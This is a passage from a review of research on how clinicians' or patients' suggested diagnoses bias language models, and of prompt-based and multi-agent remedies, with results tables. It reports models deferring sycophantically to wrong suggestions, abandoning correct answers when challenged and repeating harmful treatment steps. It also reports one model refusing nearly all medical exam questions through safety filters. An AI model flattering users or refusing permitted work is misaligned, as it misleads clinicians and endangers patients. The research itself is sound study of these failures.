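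The label did not help predict clots. Doctors diagnosed a clot within 30 days in 1.2% of the patients whose label mentioned heart failure and 1.1% of the others, but they were less likely to find it during the emergency visit itself when the label mentioned heart failure (0.08% against 0.23%). The label may not be the whole cause, because nurses did not assign labels at random and a patient who blames their heart may also tell the doctor so. Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. This has to happen before anyone orders tests, because deleting "heart failure" from the triage line of a chart that already contains a BNP result and no scan for a clot does not supply the missing scan.

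### Which lines of the chest pain case would have to go

Suppose that the chart of the man with the dissection contains the lines below, which are invented like the rest of his case.

| Line in the chart | What to do with it | What still hints at a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Triage label: "Chest pain, ?heart attack" | Keep "chest pain" and delete the rest | Nothing |
| Referral to cardiology: "Please take over care of this heart attack" | Delete | Nothing, if the word "cardiology" goes too |
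| Earlier note: "Impression: heart attack. Plan: heparin" | Delete, unless he has already had the heparin | Nothing, if he has not |
| "Aspirin given in the ambulance" | Keep, because it affects what is safe to give next | The crew's choice of drug |
| Two troponin results and no chest scan | Keep, and state that nobody has scanned the chest | The choice of tests |
| A history that mentions pain and sweating but not how the pain began or where it moved | Ask the patient again | The choice of facts |
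| Problem list: high blood pressure | Keep | Nothing in particular, since it is a risk factor for both diseases |

Removing opinions from the case text cannot restore facts that nobody recorded. If the history omits the sudden onset and the blood pressure in the left arm, the rewritten version will too. Writing "left arm pressure not measured" probably helps a little, because the model is then less likely to treat the reading as normal. The only full remedy is to go back to the patient with questions that don't presuppose the answer.

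Removing opinions is harder when an assistant reads the chart directly, because the clinician no longer chooses what the model receives. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that OpenEvidence, the maker of a medical question-answering assistant, announced a version in December 2026 that connects to any certified electronic record system and can use the patient's chart in its answers. The company says that more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, already use information from the chart. According to Seugling, the announcement gives no data on accuracy. A hospital can check whether opinions in the chart affect such a product's answers by making two copies of a dummy chart, adding a wrong triage label to one, asking the same question about each copy many times, and comparing the answers.

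### Rewriting the case before the model sees it

Using a model to clean up its own input predates the medical work. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes prompting a language model to extract the part of a user's text that is "unbiased and not their opinion" and to restate the question without the user's preference. The model then answers from the rewritten text. One variant keeps the original text alongside the rewritten version, which would not work for blinding because the input would still contain the hypothesis.

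*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar step to 2,697 questions that patients sent to an online medical service. A model rewrites each message as a short third-person case description, followed by "What is the most likely diagnosis?" It removes expressions of fear, irrelevant personal details, and requests for treatment or reassurance, but keeps the symptoms, their timing, the medical history and any test results. To check that no clinical content has changed, a second prompt extracts the facts from the original message, and a third compares them with the rewritten case and reports anything added or missing.

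The procedure is less clear about how to handle the opinion that matters most here, the user's own guess. The rewriting prompt keeps a diagnosis the patient suggested, rephrased as something "the patient wonders" about. The checking prompt accepts a disease name only if it is among the extracted facts. These instructions conflict, so it is uncertain how many guesses survived. The extraction prompt also counts diagnoses and statements from clinicians as objective findings. That is reasonable for a patient's message, but in the chest pain case it would preserve "Impression: heart attack" as a fact.

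Patients' questions rarely have one provably correct answer, so Li and colleagues had three leading models list the plausible, highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses for each question. Safety-critical diagnoses are those dangerous enough that a doctor would want to consider ruling them out. A diagnosis went on a reference list if at least two of the three models put it there. The researchers then tested five other models on the original and rewritten questions. In the table, "plausible" is the share of a model's suggestions that were on the plausible list, and the last two columns give the share of the corresponding reference list that the model named. Each cell shows the result for the original question, then for the rewritten one.

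| Model | Diagnoses listed | Plausible | Highly likely covered | Safety-critical covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.53 → 3.76 | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.48 → 3.42 | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.62 → 3.58 | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.63 → 3.50 | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% |
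| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.73 → 3.55 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% |

Rewriting made every model's lists of diagnoses shorter and more plausible, but the lists covered fewer of the highly likely and safety-critical conditions. GPT-5-mini's lists changed most. Multiplying their length by their plausibility suggests that the model dropped roughly 2.8 plausible diagnoses per question along with 1.2 implausible ones.

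Li and colleagues do not treat either version as better, and point out that rewriting moved the models closer to the doctors who originally answered these patients. Those doctors named 2.18 diagnoses on average and covered only 16.7% of the safety-critical list. For a second opinion, though, rewriting seems worse, because a tidier list helps the clinician less than learning of a dangerous diagnosis they have missed.

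Removing opinions may not have caused the loss. When the researchers removed only the guesses and irrelevant details, the results stayed close to those for the original messages. Changing the format or the tone had larger effects. The new closing question probably contributed, because it asks for one diagnosis and the rewriting prompt forbids asking for a list. If so, a hospital could avoid much of the loss by deleting the opinions and ending with a request for a ranked differential. Li and colleagues did not test that combination.

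Rewriting the messages also made the models less likely to call the information insufficient for a diagnosis, and changing the question might not fix this. For GPT-5-mini, the share of replies that did so fell from 94.6% with the original messages to 22.5% with the rewritten ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, it fell from 63.9% to 14.6%. A tidy case description may look more complete than a worried patient's rambling message, even when both contain the same facts.

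The coverage figures depend on reference lists that were incomplete. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 50 questions and agreed that at least one safety-critical diagnosis was missing for ten of the questions. Nearly all the omissions they agreed on were in the plausible and safety-critical lists, so the figures for highly likely conditions are more reliable.

None of this measures how well rewriting protects a model from a clinician's wrong hypothesis. The messages came from patients, not all of whom had suggested a diagnosis, and the study did not separate right guesses from wrong ones. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers added to exam questions a belief that contradicted GPT-4.1-mini's usual answer, and its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 49.2%. But they did not rewrite those questions to see whether accuracy recovered. If the rewriter removes every trace of the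 hypothesis, the result is a blind consultation, with the same benefits and the same loss when the clinician was right. Nobody yet knows how much of the protection remains if the rewriter leaves a trace.

### Letting a second model make the diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues, whose simulated patients were convinced of a wrong diagnosis, also tested splitting the work between two models. The first model interviewed the patient for three rounds, as before. The researchers then gave the complete transcript, including the first model's replies, to o1-mini, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, which chose one of the four options. They wanted to combine a fluent interviewer with a more careful diagnostician.

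The table shows accuracy with a neutral and a convinced patient, first when the interviewing model made the diagnosis and then when o1-mini made it. Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of patient. The last column is the recovered share, defined earlier, as reported by Zuo and colleagues.

| Interviewing model | Alone: neutral / convinced | Gap | With o1-mini: neutral / convinced | Remaining gap | Reported recovery |
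|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% / 65.8% | 7.0 | 81.0% / 75.5% | 5.5 | 139% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% / 48.5% | 19.5 | 78.5% / 67.3% | 11.2 | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% / 35.5% | 25.8 | 78.3% / 65.8% | 12.5 | 117% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% / 73.8% | 8.5 | 85.2% / 72.8% | 12.4 | −12% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% / 47.5% | 22.0 | 77.8% / 67.2% | 10.6 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% / 25.0% | 39.0 | 78.5% / 63.7% | 14.8 | 99% |

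Apart from GPT-4o, the reported recoveries run from 90% to 139%, which suggests that the second model undid nearly all the damage. The remaining gaps of 5.5 to 14.8 points show that it did not. As with Gemini 1.5 Pro earlier, the recovery figures include o1-mini's greater skill. In the notation used earlier, the accuracy regained with a convinced patient splits into two parts:

M′ − M = (N′ − N) + [(N − M) − (N′ − M′)]

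The first part is the gain with a neutral patient, and the second is how much the gap narrowed. Of the 30.3 points regained for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, 17.0 came from o1-mini's greater skill and 13.3 from a narrower gap. The gap shrank by 52%, which is a useful improvement but well below the reported 117%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap shrank by 62%, the largest reduction of the six. The change for Gemini 1.5 Pro is small enough that chance variation between runs could have produced it.

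When GPT-4o conducted the interview, adding o1-mini as the second model widened the accuracy gap between neutral and convinced patients from 8.5 points to 12.4. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points with a neutral patient and fell by 1.0 with a convinced one. Zuo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already reasoned well enough to resist the patient, leaving o1-mini little to add. That explains the lack of a gain but not the wider gap. When diagnosing from GPT-4o's interviews, o1-mini was more easily misled than GPT-4o.

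Yet o1-mini was hard to mislead when it interviewed the patient itself. Its accuracy fell only from 87.2% with a neutral patient to 85.1% with a convinced one. When it read other models' interviews with convinced patients, its accuracy was between 63.7% and 75.5%, or 10 to 21 points lower than when it interviewed such patients itself.

Zuo and colleagues attribute this to biased framing that persists in the transcript, and think that weaker interviewers reinforce the patient's story more. This could happen in at least two ways. An interviewer that has accepted the patient's theory may ask fewer questions that could contradict it, so the transcript lacks the answers. Its replies may also endorse the theory, so o1-mini reads the wrong diagnosis from the patient and again from what looks like a doctor. Linzmayer and Elhadad's findings on attribution suggest that the endorsement could do more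 harm than the patient's original claim. Giving o1-mini only the patient's side of each transcript would help separate the two explanations.

No pairing did as well as o1-mini alone, with either kind of patient. Zuo and colleagues defend the pairing because o1-mini costs more to run and is less suited to conversation. Those are good reasons in a service that talks to patients, but they matter less to a clinician who has already taken the history and can give the findings directly to o1-mini.

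If a discussion with one model has gone wrong, forwarding the whole conversation to another is a poor way to get a fresh opinion. Giving the second model only a list of findings in a new session should be safer. The extraction prompt from Li and colleagues could produce such a list, once someone changes its rule that treats clinicians' diagnoses as objective facts. The researchers used the prompt's output similarly, giving it to the three models that drew up the reference lists so that the patients' wording would not affect them.

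*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a stricter use of a second reader. When a model proposes a diagnosis, the system starts a separate session to review it against the patient's evidence. The system accepts the diagnosis only if the reviewer agrees and quotes supporting passages from the record, which the software checks against the original text. The reviewer sees the proposed diagnosis, so it is not blind. Requiring quotations could still expose a diagnosis based only on a suspicion, unless the record contains that suspicion and the reviewer quotes it.

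## Warning the model about bias or about the clinician's uncertainty

Sometimes the clinician's hypothesis has to stay in the model's input, because the clinician wants to discuss it or has no time to remove it. A hospital can then add a sentence or two telling the model how to treat the hypothesis. This takes almost no effort and works with any model.

Researchers have tested four kinds of instruction. The table adapts each one to the man with chest pain.

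| Instruction | How it might read in the chest pain case |
|---|---|
| General warning about a bias | "The most common cause of chest pain isn't always the right one. Rely on this patient's findings." |
| Worked examples | A solved case in which a doctor suggests a wrong disease and the answer repeats it, labelled as a mistake. A second case may show an answer that resists the suggestion. |
| Order to separate opinion from fact | "List what someone measured or observed, then list the opinions. Base your diagnosis on the first list." |
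| Statement about the clinician | "I'm not sure this is a heart attack, and I may have made a mistake." |

Unlike the others, a statement about the clinician is a factual claim, which may be false. It also gives the model a reason to discount the hypothesis. The experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that models defer because they treat an opinion as evidence. If so, telling them that the evidence is weak should work better than a general warning about bias. The published results fit this, but the tests differ too much for a firm comparison.

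### Warnings and worked examples on exam questions

An early test used the same 1,273 licensing-exam questions that Zuo and colleagues later turned into conversations. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer to each question and called the result BiasMedQA. They wrote seven such sentences, each representing a different bias:

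- The patient is convinced of the answer.
- The model recently diagnosed a similar patient with it.
- The model was previously confident of it.
- Doctors most often diagnose it in such cases.
- People from the patient's culture commonly treat it with herbal remedies.
- The hospital has used it for ten years.
- Most colleagues believe it.

None of these is quite a clinician naming a suspected disease, so the results apply only loosely to a clinician's hypothesis.

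All six models were less accurate with the added sentences. GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points from 72.7%, and GPT-3.5's fell by an average of 17.8 points from 49.7%. The claim about colleagues lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 24.9 points across the models.

The researchers then added a short warning to the instructions. When a question contained the sentence about what doctors most often diagnose, the warning included "the most common diagnosis is not always the correct one". Warnings raised average accuracy on the biased questions by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models, and made no difference to PMC Llama 13B, a small medical model. GPT-3.5 regained 6.1 points, about a third of the accuracy it had lost to bias, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, regained a little over half of its loss.

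Even these modest gains may be smaller in practice, because each question came with the warning written for the bias it contained. A hospital doesn't know in advance which bias a message will contain, so it would have to use a general warning or a long list of specific ones.

Worked examples had less consistent effects. One version of the prompt included a different exam question with the same kind of biasing sentence and a biased answer labelled as incorrect. Another version added a second such question, answered correctly. With both examples, GPT-3.5 gained 5.2 points and Llama 2 70B lost 4.1. PaLM 2, a Google model, left 99.5% of the questions unanswered because the requests for medical advice triggered its safety filters.

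GPT-4 did best with both examples, averaging 75.2% on the biased questions, compared with 72.7% on unbiased questions without any examples. The abstract and an earlier preprint of the study, *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024), both make the general claim that the strategies did not fully restore accuracy. That holds for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral but doesn't fit the GPT-4 figures.

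The examples may have made GPT-4 better at exam questions in general. The main text doesn't report accuracy on unbiased questions with the examples included, so it is hard to tell. GPT-4 may also have learned that the suggested option is always wrong, which was true in both examples and in every biased test question. A model that rules out the suggested option has fewer options left, so it can score higher than it did on unbiased questions without reasoning any better. With a real clinician, a model that did this would reject the clinician's suspicion even when it was correct.

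These models are now mostly of historical interest, and some later ones lose so little accuracy to bias that there is little to recover. In *HALF* (2025), o4-mini scored 92.5% on the neutral questions and an average of only 1.9 points lower when biasing sentences were added. But DeepSeek V3's score fell 25.1 points with the claim about what doctors most often diagnose and 19.9 with the claim about colleagues.

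### The same methods on medical images

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested similar instructions on 24 models that can read images. Each of its 2,122 medical images came with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. A user, writing as a patient, a medical student or a physician, then suggested a wrong option. The sycophancy rate was the share of answers that matched this suggestion.

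Their general warning told the model to rely on the image and on established medical knowledge, and to "never accept or amplify any claim from the user without verifying it". They also tried showing the model one example of a model giving in to a wrong suggestion, and then two examples, one of giving in and one of resisting. The table shows the sycophancy rate for seven of the 24 models.

| Model | No added instruction | Warning | One example | Two examples |
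|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.4% | 39.9% | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Grok-2-Vision | 90.0% | 61.9% | 60.1% | 58.9% |
| MedDr | 58.5% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-Med V1.5 | 98.8% | 97.8% | 96.5% | 96.1% |

The rate fell in all 24 models, and two examples worked best in each. Commercial models improved most, while LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, hardly changed. The plain warning worked nearly as well as the examples in the strongest models, and it is much easier to write.

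The remaining rates overstate deference, because a model would sometimes pick the same wrong option without the user's suggestion. With no added instruction, GPT-4.1 matched the wrong suggestion in 59.2% of cases but changed its answer in only 50.6%, so in at least 8.5% of cases it would have chosen that option anyway.

Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the models chose the correct option when a warning accompanied a wrong suggestion, so we cannot calculate what share of the lost accuracy the warnings restored. A model could reject the user's option and still choose another wrong one. The researchers say that the warnings did not reduce accuracy on questions that contained no suggestion, but every suggestion in the main test was wrong, so neither result shows whether the warnings also make models reject correct suggestions.

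The researchers tested for over-correction separately, without the warnings. When a user challenged an answer and asked the model to choose again, many models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In another version, the user suggested the correct option after the model had answered wrongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the correction 91.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so only 17.4% of the time, although it followed most of the wrong suggestions that came with the question. Repeating this test with the warnings would show whether they make a model harder to correct.

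### When examples teach a model to disagree

An older experiment shows that examples in a prompt can work very badly. *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gave three small models 445 yes-or-no questions about medical research, along with a physician's answer to each. Every prompt began with sample conversations between a physician and an assistant. There were four versions of these samples, which differed in when the two agreed and in the order of the conversations.

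Because there are only two possible answers, a model's accuracy also shows how often it agreed with the physician. The table converts the published accuracies into agreement rates for two versions of the samples.

| Model and samples | Agreed when the physician was right | Agreed when the physician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, version 1 | 22% | 21% |
| Meditron-7B, version 2 | 97% | 93% |
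| Mistral-7B, version 1 | 43% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, version 2 | 70% | 15% |

Meditron usually contradicted the physician after one set of samples and nearly always agreed after the other, almost regardless of whether the physician was right. Yet it could answer more than 80% of the questions correctly when no physician gave an opinion. Mistral distinguished the physician's right answers from the wrong ones, but after the first set of samples it rejected more than half of the right ones.

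The loss of accuracy is clearest with a competent physician. Mistral scored 84% on its own. When given the answers of a simulated physician who was right 90% of the time, it scored 49% with the first set of samples and 71% with the second. It scored 95% with the first set when the physician was always wrong, so a test that used only wrong physicians would have favoured that set.

Larger, newer models probably pick up such crude habits less easily, but anyone writing examples for a diagnostic assistant should still include some in which the clinician is right and the model agrees.

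### Telling the model to separate opinion from fact

Zuo and colleagues tested two related prompts on their simulated patients. In the bias-aware prompt, they told the model to look for possible bias by distinguishing the patient's assertions from clinical facts. In the fact-separating prompt, which they call "step-by-step", they told it to separate objective data from subjective content before deciding. The table shows changes in percentage points, with the recovered share in brackets.

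| Model | Accuracy lost to the convinced patient | Change with bias-aware prompt | Change with fact-separating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | −2.5 (−36%) | +2.0 (29%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | +0.5 (3%) | +2.5 (13%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | +1.8 (7%) | −2.5 (−10%) |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | +2.2 (26%) | −2.9 (−34%) |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 22.0 | −2.5 (−11%) | −7.0 (−32%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 | +7.8 (20%) | −5.9 (−15%) |

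Neither prompt recovered a third of the lost accuracy in any model. The fact-separating prompt made four of the six worse, including GPT-4o, the most accurate of them. It lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy to 19.1%, which is worse than guessing. A prompt telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects did better, and the next section covers it.

Zuo and colleagues suggest that the bias-aware prompt failed because biased framing is mixed with plausible descriptions of symptoms, making it hard to distinguish from reasonable inference. For example, the man with the dissection might be sure he is having a heart attack. He talks at length about the pressure in his chest, the sweating and his father's heart attack, and mentions only in passing that the pain has moved to his back. These details are all true, but a model that discards his opinion and keeps his facts still has an account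 that favours a heart attack.

The answer format may also have made the fact-separating prompt less effective. At the end of the conversation, the model had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so it could not write out the facts and opinions before choosing. Schmidgall and colleagues also asked for a single letter, as did Yuan and colleagues. Clinicians should probably ask the model to list the facts and opinions separately before it gives a diagnosis, although these experiments did not test that.

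### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure or inexperienced

Lopez and colleagues got better results when they reran their journal cases on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both without extended reasoning, and on Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning.

The study tested three changes to the prompt. The first changed the system prompt to describe the user as "an inexperienced clinician that is highly prone to making mistakes". The second added a statement of doubt before the clinician's differential and next steps. The statement began, "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case", and said that the clinician suspected errors and wanted an unbiased, independent analysis. The third combined the first two.

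The statement of doubt therefore also repeats the instruction to work independently. The system prompt already contained that instruction in every condition, so repeating it probably explains little of the effect. However, the instruction might matter more when it appears next to the clinician's list, and the researchers did not test the doubt and the instruction separately.

All three changes eliminated the drop in inclusion that misleading input had caused for GPT-5 (10.4 points) and Gemini (2.9 points). GPT-5 provides the strongest evidence because its drop was the largest. For Claude, the inexperienced-clinician prompt eliminated a 3.2-point drop. The statement of doubt raised Claude's inclusion to 73.0% and the combination raised it to 73.6%, both higher than the 70.5% with the vignette alone. Perhaps an incomplete list from a doctor who admits to doubts leads the model to look for what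 is missing.

None of the changes reduced the benefit of expert input. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it and ranked it first about as often as before.

The order of the list improved much less under misleading input. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the changes improved leading-diagnosis accuracy little or not at all. Claude's rose from 35.9% to 40.3% with the inexperienced-clinician prompt, 43.0% with the statement of doubt and 42.2% with both. Lopez and colleagues report that 43.0% and 42.2% were still significantly below Claude's accuracy with the vignette alone, but that 40.3% was not. This would make sense if they had measured vignette-alone accuracy again with each prompt, and the inexperienced-clinician prompt had lowered it even though nobody had suggested a diagnosis.

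If the models kept the clinician's diagnoses and added more of their own, that would explain most of this pattern. A missing diagnosis would return to the list, a correct one would stay on it, and the order would change little. In the chest pain case, dissection might reappear in third place while heart attack stayed first.

### Effects on harmful next steps

The prompt changes also made the models less likely to repeat harmful steps from the misleading input. Clinicians had rated each step by the worst harm it could cause. Each cell in the table shows the share of harmful steps repeated before and after the prompt change, averaged across the three models.

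| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% → 20.7% | 23.2% → 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% → 19.0% | 24.2% → 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% → 23.5% | 7.7% → 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% → 23.5% | 3.7% → 2.9% |

The figures for errors repeated in more than half of the runs show which errors a model makes persistently. They are relevant to majority filtering, covered later. A clinician who asks only once can also encounter occasional errors, and for the most dangerous steps, these fell much less than the persistent ones.

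GPT-5 responded least to the new prompts. Before the changes, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once (starting heparin in a patient with a dissection is a step of this kind). With the new prompts, it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%. The percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so the highest figure is three steps above the original and may be due to chance. But there is no sign of a reliable improvement either. Claude did much better and repeated at most 18% of the steps at any level of harm.

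The supplement casts some doubt on these figures because its printed example of misleading input with the statement of doubt appears to contain the correct diagnosis and the expert's next steps. If the models had received that text, they would have had no harmful steps to repeat. A copying error in the supplement seems more likely, for two reasons. Inclusion would probably have been far above 73% if the input had contained the correct diagnosis. Persistent repetition of mild and moderate steps also fell with the inexperienced-clinician prompt, which left the clinician's text unchanged.

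### Whether the statement is true

Lopez and colleagues recommend that software ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and attach the flag to the message. When the clinician is unsure, this is honest and gives the model useful information. But it doesn't help when the clinician is confident and wrong, because a doctor who has seen the raised troponin and feels certain of a heart attack won't tick a box marked "unsure".

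A hospital could cover that case by adding the statement to every message, but some messages would then express doubts that the clinician doesn't have. The inexperienced-clinician prompt is also awkward for a senior doctor. It tells the model to welcome "the inexperienced clinician" and to mark which diagnoses in the combined list came from that person, so a consultant might see their own suggestions labelled as an inexperienced clinician's.

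Falsely telling the model that the clinician is guessing could also lead it to give a sound hypothesis too little weight. Suppose the findings alone make dissection 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4, and an experienced doctor then suspects it. If such doctors are eight times as likely to suspect dissection when it is present as when it is absent, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the model wrongly believes the doctor is guessing and uses a factor of two, the odds rise only to 1 to 2, or 33%. These numbers are invented, and models don't necessarily calculate this way.

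The results with expert input are reassuring on this point, but the models could check those hypotheses against the vignettes, because the researchers had excluded cases whose diagnosis could not be reached that way. A model warned that the doctor is error-prone may give less weight to a suspicion based on something that isn't in the notes.

More accurate wording might avoid some of this. The clinician could write "This is a working diagnosis that nobody has confirmed," which is true of nearly every early suspicion, and add what prompted it. Lopez and colleagues tested only the stronger statements, so this milder one may protect less. All three of their models date from 2025, so a hospital would need to test the wording on its current model, using both correct and wrong hypotheses, including some that the notes alone can't confirm.

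## Making the model consider alternatives to the suggested diagnosis

A model warned about bias may still give the same answer it would have given without the warning, and the clinician cannot tell whether this has happened. Another approach is to require the answer to include specific items, such as a minimum number of alternative diagnoses, the findings that count against the suspected diagnosis, or the dangerous conditions not yet ruled out. The clinician can then see if the model has left any of these out.

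Asking for alternatives and contrary evidence may also improve how the model ranks the diagnoses. Once the model has written that a 40-point difference in blood pressure between the arms doesn't fit a heart attack, that sentence becomes part of its input and can influence the rest of its answer. The instruction should therefore ask for the alternatives and the contrary evidence before the conclusion.

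In the chest pain case, the clinician could add this after the findings:

> I suspect a heart attack and plan to start heparin. Before you comment on that:
> 1. List at least four other diagnoses that could explain the findings.
> 2. For the heart attack and each alternative, state which findings fit and which do not.
> 3. Name every condition that could kill this patient within a day and that no test has ruled out. For each, name the test that would rule it out.
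> 4. Rank all the diagnoses together, and state whether it is safe to give heparin before those tests are done.

The clinician's hypothesis is still in the input, so it can influence which alternatives the model lists as well as how it ranks them. The instruction also can't name dissection, because a clinician who had thought of dissection wouldn't need the help.

### Where the instruction can fail

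The model may omit the correct diagnosis even when it lists several alternatives. For a patient with a dissection, it could list angina, acid reflux, a clot in the lungs and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). Asking separately about conditions that could kill the patient may bring up the dissection, because that list would leave out less dangerous conditions such as reflux.

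The model may list dissection but rank it fourth because the raised troponin seems to point to the heart. Or it may take dissection seriously at first and then dismiss it, for instance by suggesting that someone used the wrong cuff size on one arm. A clinician may find this harder to catch than an omission because the answer looks thorough.

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tests a system that diagnoses problems through questions and evidence, and scores the quality of its candidate diagnoses separately from its final answer. On 100 cases, the full system scored 89.2 for its candidates and 79.2 for its final answer. Without the step that adds new hypotheses, these scores fell to 79.3 and 76.5. Without the step that makes the final choice, the candidate score stayed at 89.2 and the final-answer score fell to 76.0. Removing the hypothesis step therefore lowered the candidate score by almost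 ten points but the final-answer score by less than three, which suggests that the system often failed to choose the better candidates it had found. The system was not designed specifically for medicine, so the effects may differ in size there.

### A prompt to consider everything

Zuo and colleagues tested a mild version of this remedy with their simulated patients. Their "all-inclusive" prompt, which told the model to "consider all relevant medical aspects" before responding, was the only one of their three prompts that raised accuracy with the convinced patient in all six models.

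| Model | Points lost to the convinced patient | Points regained with the prompt | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 4.8 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 3.7 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 5.5 | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 4.3 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 | 4.6 | 12% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 22.0 | 2.5 | 11% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation across repeated runs was below one point. But the two models at the top of the table had lost less accuracy to begin with, and the prompt did not work much better in them. If the prompt had mainly weakened the patient's influence, the models that the patient influenced most should have gained most. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than five times as much accuracy as Gemini 1.5 Pro but regained only 0.9 points more, so the prompt seems more likely to have improved diagnosis in general than to have reduced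 deference to the patient.

Results with an unbiased patient would help settle the question, but, as noted earlier, Zuo and colleagues don't report them for their prompts.

The prompt may work by making the model consider several possibilities before it settles on the diagnosis the patient suggested. Another possible explanation is that the models asked broader questions and obtained a better history, since the prompt applied during the three-round interview as well as at the end. The models also only had to choose among four printed options, so the test can't show whether the prompt helps a model think of a diagnosis it would otherwise have left out, which is the main reason to ask for alternatives.

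### Giving one agent the job of disagreeing

A developer can set up several agents, each a copy of the model with its own instructions, and tell one of them to object, rather than asking one model to question itself. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this idea, done partly because training doctors to recognise their own biases has not eliminated them.

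They collected 16 cases in which doctors had made a wrong diagnosis because of a cognitive bias. Fifteen came from published case reports and one from a critical care doctor's own experience. The agents received only what was known up to the original doctors' first diagnosis. In the most successful version, GPT-4 Turbo played four roles:

- Junior Resident I gave the first diagnosis and, after the discussion, the final one. The instructions described this doctor as quick to make assumptions but open to feedback.
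- Junior Resident II was the devil's advocate, who pointed out inconsistencies and argued for other diagnoses.
- The Senior Doctor identified cognitive biases and kept the others from settling too early.
- The Recorder summarised the discussion.

A second version replaced the Senior Doctor with a specialist in the relevant field, and a third had neither. The researchers ran each version five times on every case, for 80 runs per version. They also gave the cases to three doctors with at least five years' experience, who each named a leading diagnosis and two others.

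| Group | First or leading diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| Four agents, with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Four agents, with a Senior Doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Human doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

The rise from 0% to 76% is a poor measure of what the devil's advocate contributed. The researchers had told the agent that made the first diagnosis to be hasty, and they did not run GPT-4 Turbo alone with an ordinary request for two diagnoses. The "after" figure also counts two diagnoses instead of one. In an earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024), which gives results for each case, the correct diagnosis was among the final two in 64 of 80 runs. The paper reports that it came first in 57, but the rows of its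 table add up to 52. Even 52 is a large rise from zero, though an unknown part of it is due to the first agent's instruction to be hasty.

The devil's advocate was present in all three versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect either. The Senior Doctor's version beat the specialist's by six runs out of 80, which could easily be chance. The comparison with human doctors is also weak. Ke and colleagues report it as statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the test treats the 80 runs as independent when they are five repeats of the same 16 cases.

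The choice of cases favours any method that challenges the leading diagnosis. The first diagnosis that came to mind was wrong in every case, so the devil's advocate could never talk the group out of a correct one. GPT-4 Turbo may also have seen the answers in training, because its training data ran to April 2023 and the published reports date from 2015 to 2023. The unpublished case offers some reassurance, because the earlier version of the study records the correct diagnosis in all five runs, but it is only one case.

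The most important difference from a case where a clinician suggests the diagnosis is that the wrong diagnosis came from one agent, not a user, and another agent objected to it. A model may be more likely to drop its own hasty guess when another agent objects than to contradict the doctor who is asking for help.

In three of the 16 cases, no run of the earlier version ended with the correct diagnosis among the final two. One was an elderly woman whose doctors had mistaken widespread tuberculosis for heart failure. The important clue was that she took infliximab, which suppresses the immune system, but her doctors learned this only later. If the agents did not have that fact either, debate could not have supplied it. In 12 other runs, the agents found the correct diagnosis but put it second.

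### Later systems with a challenger

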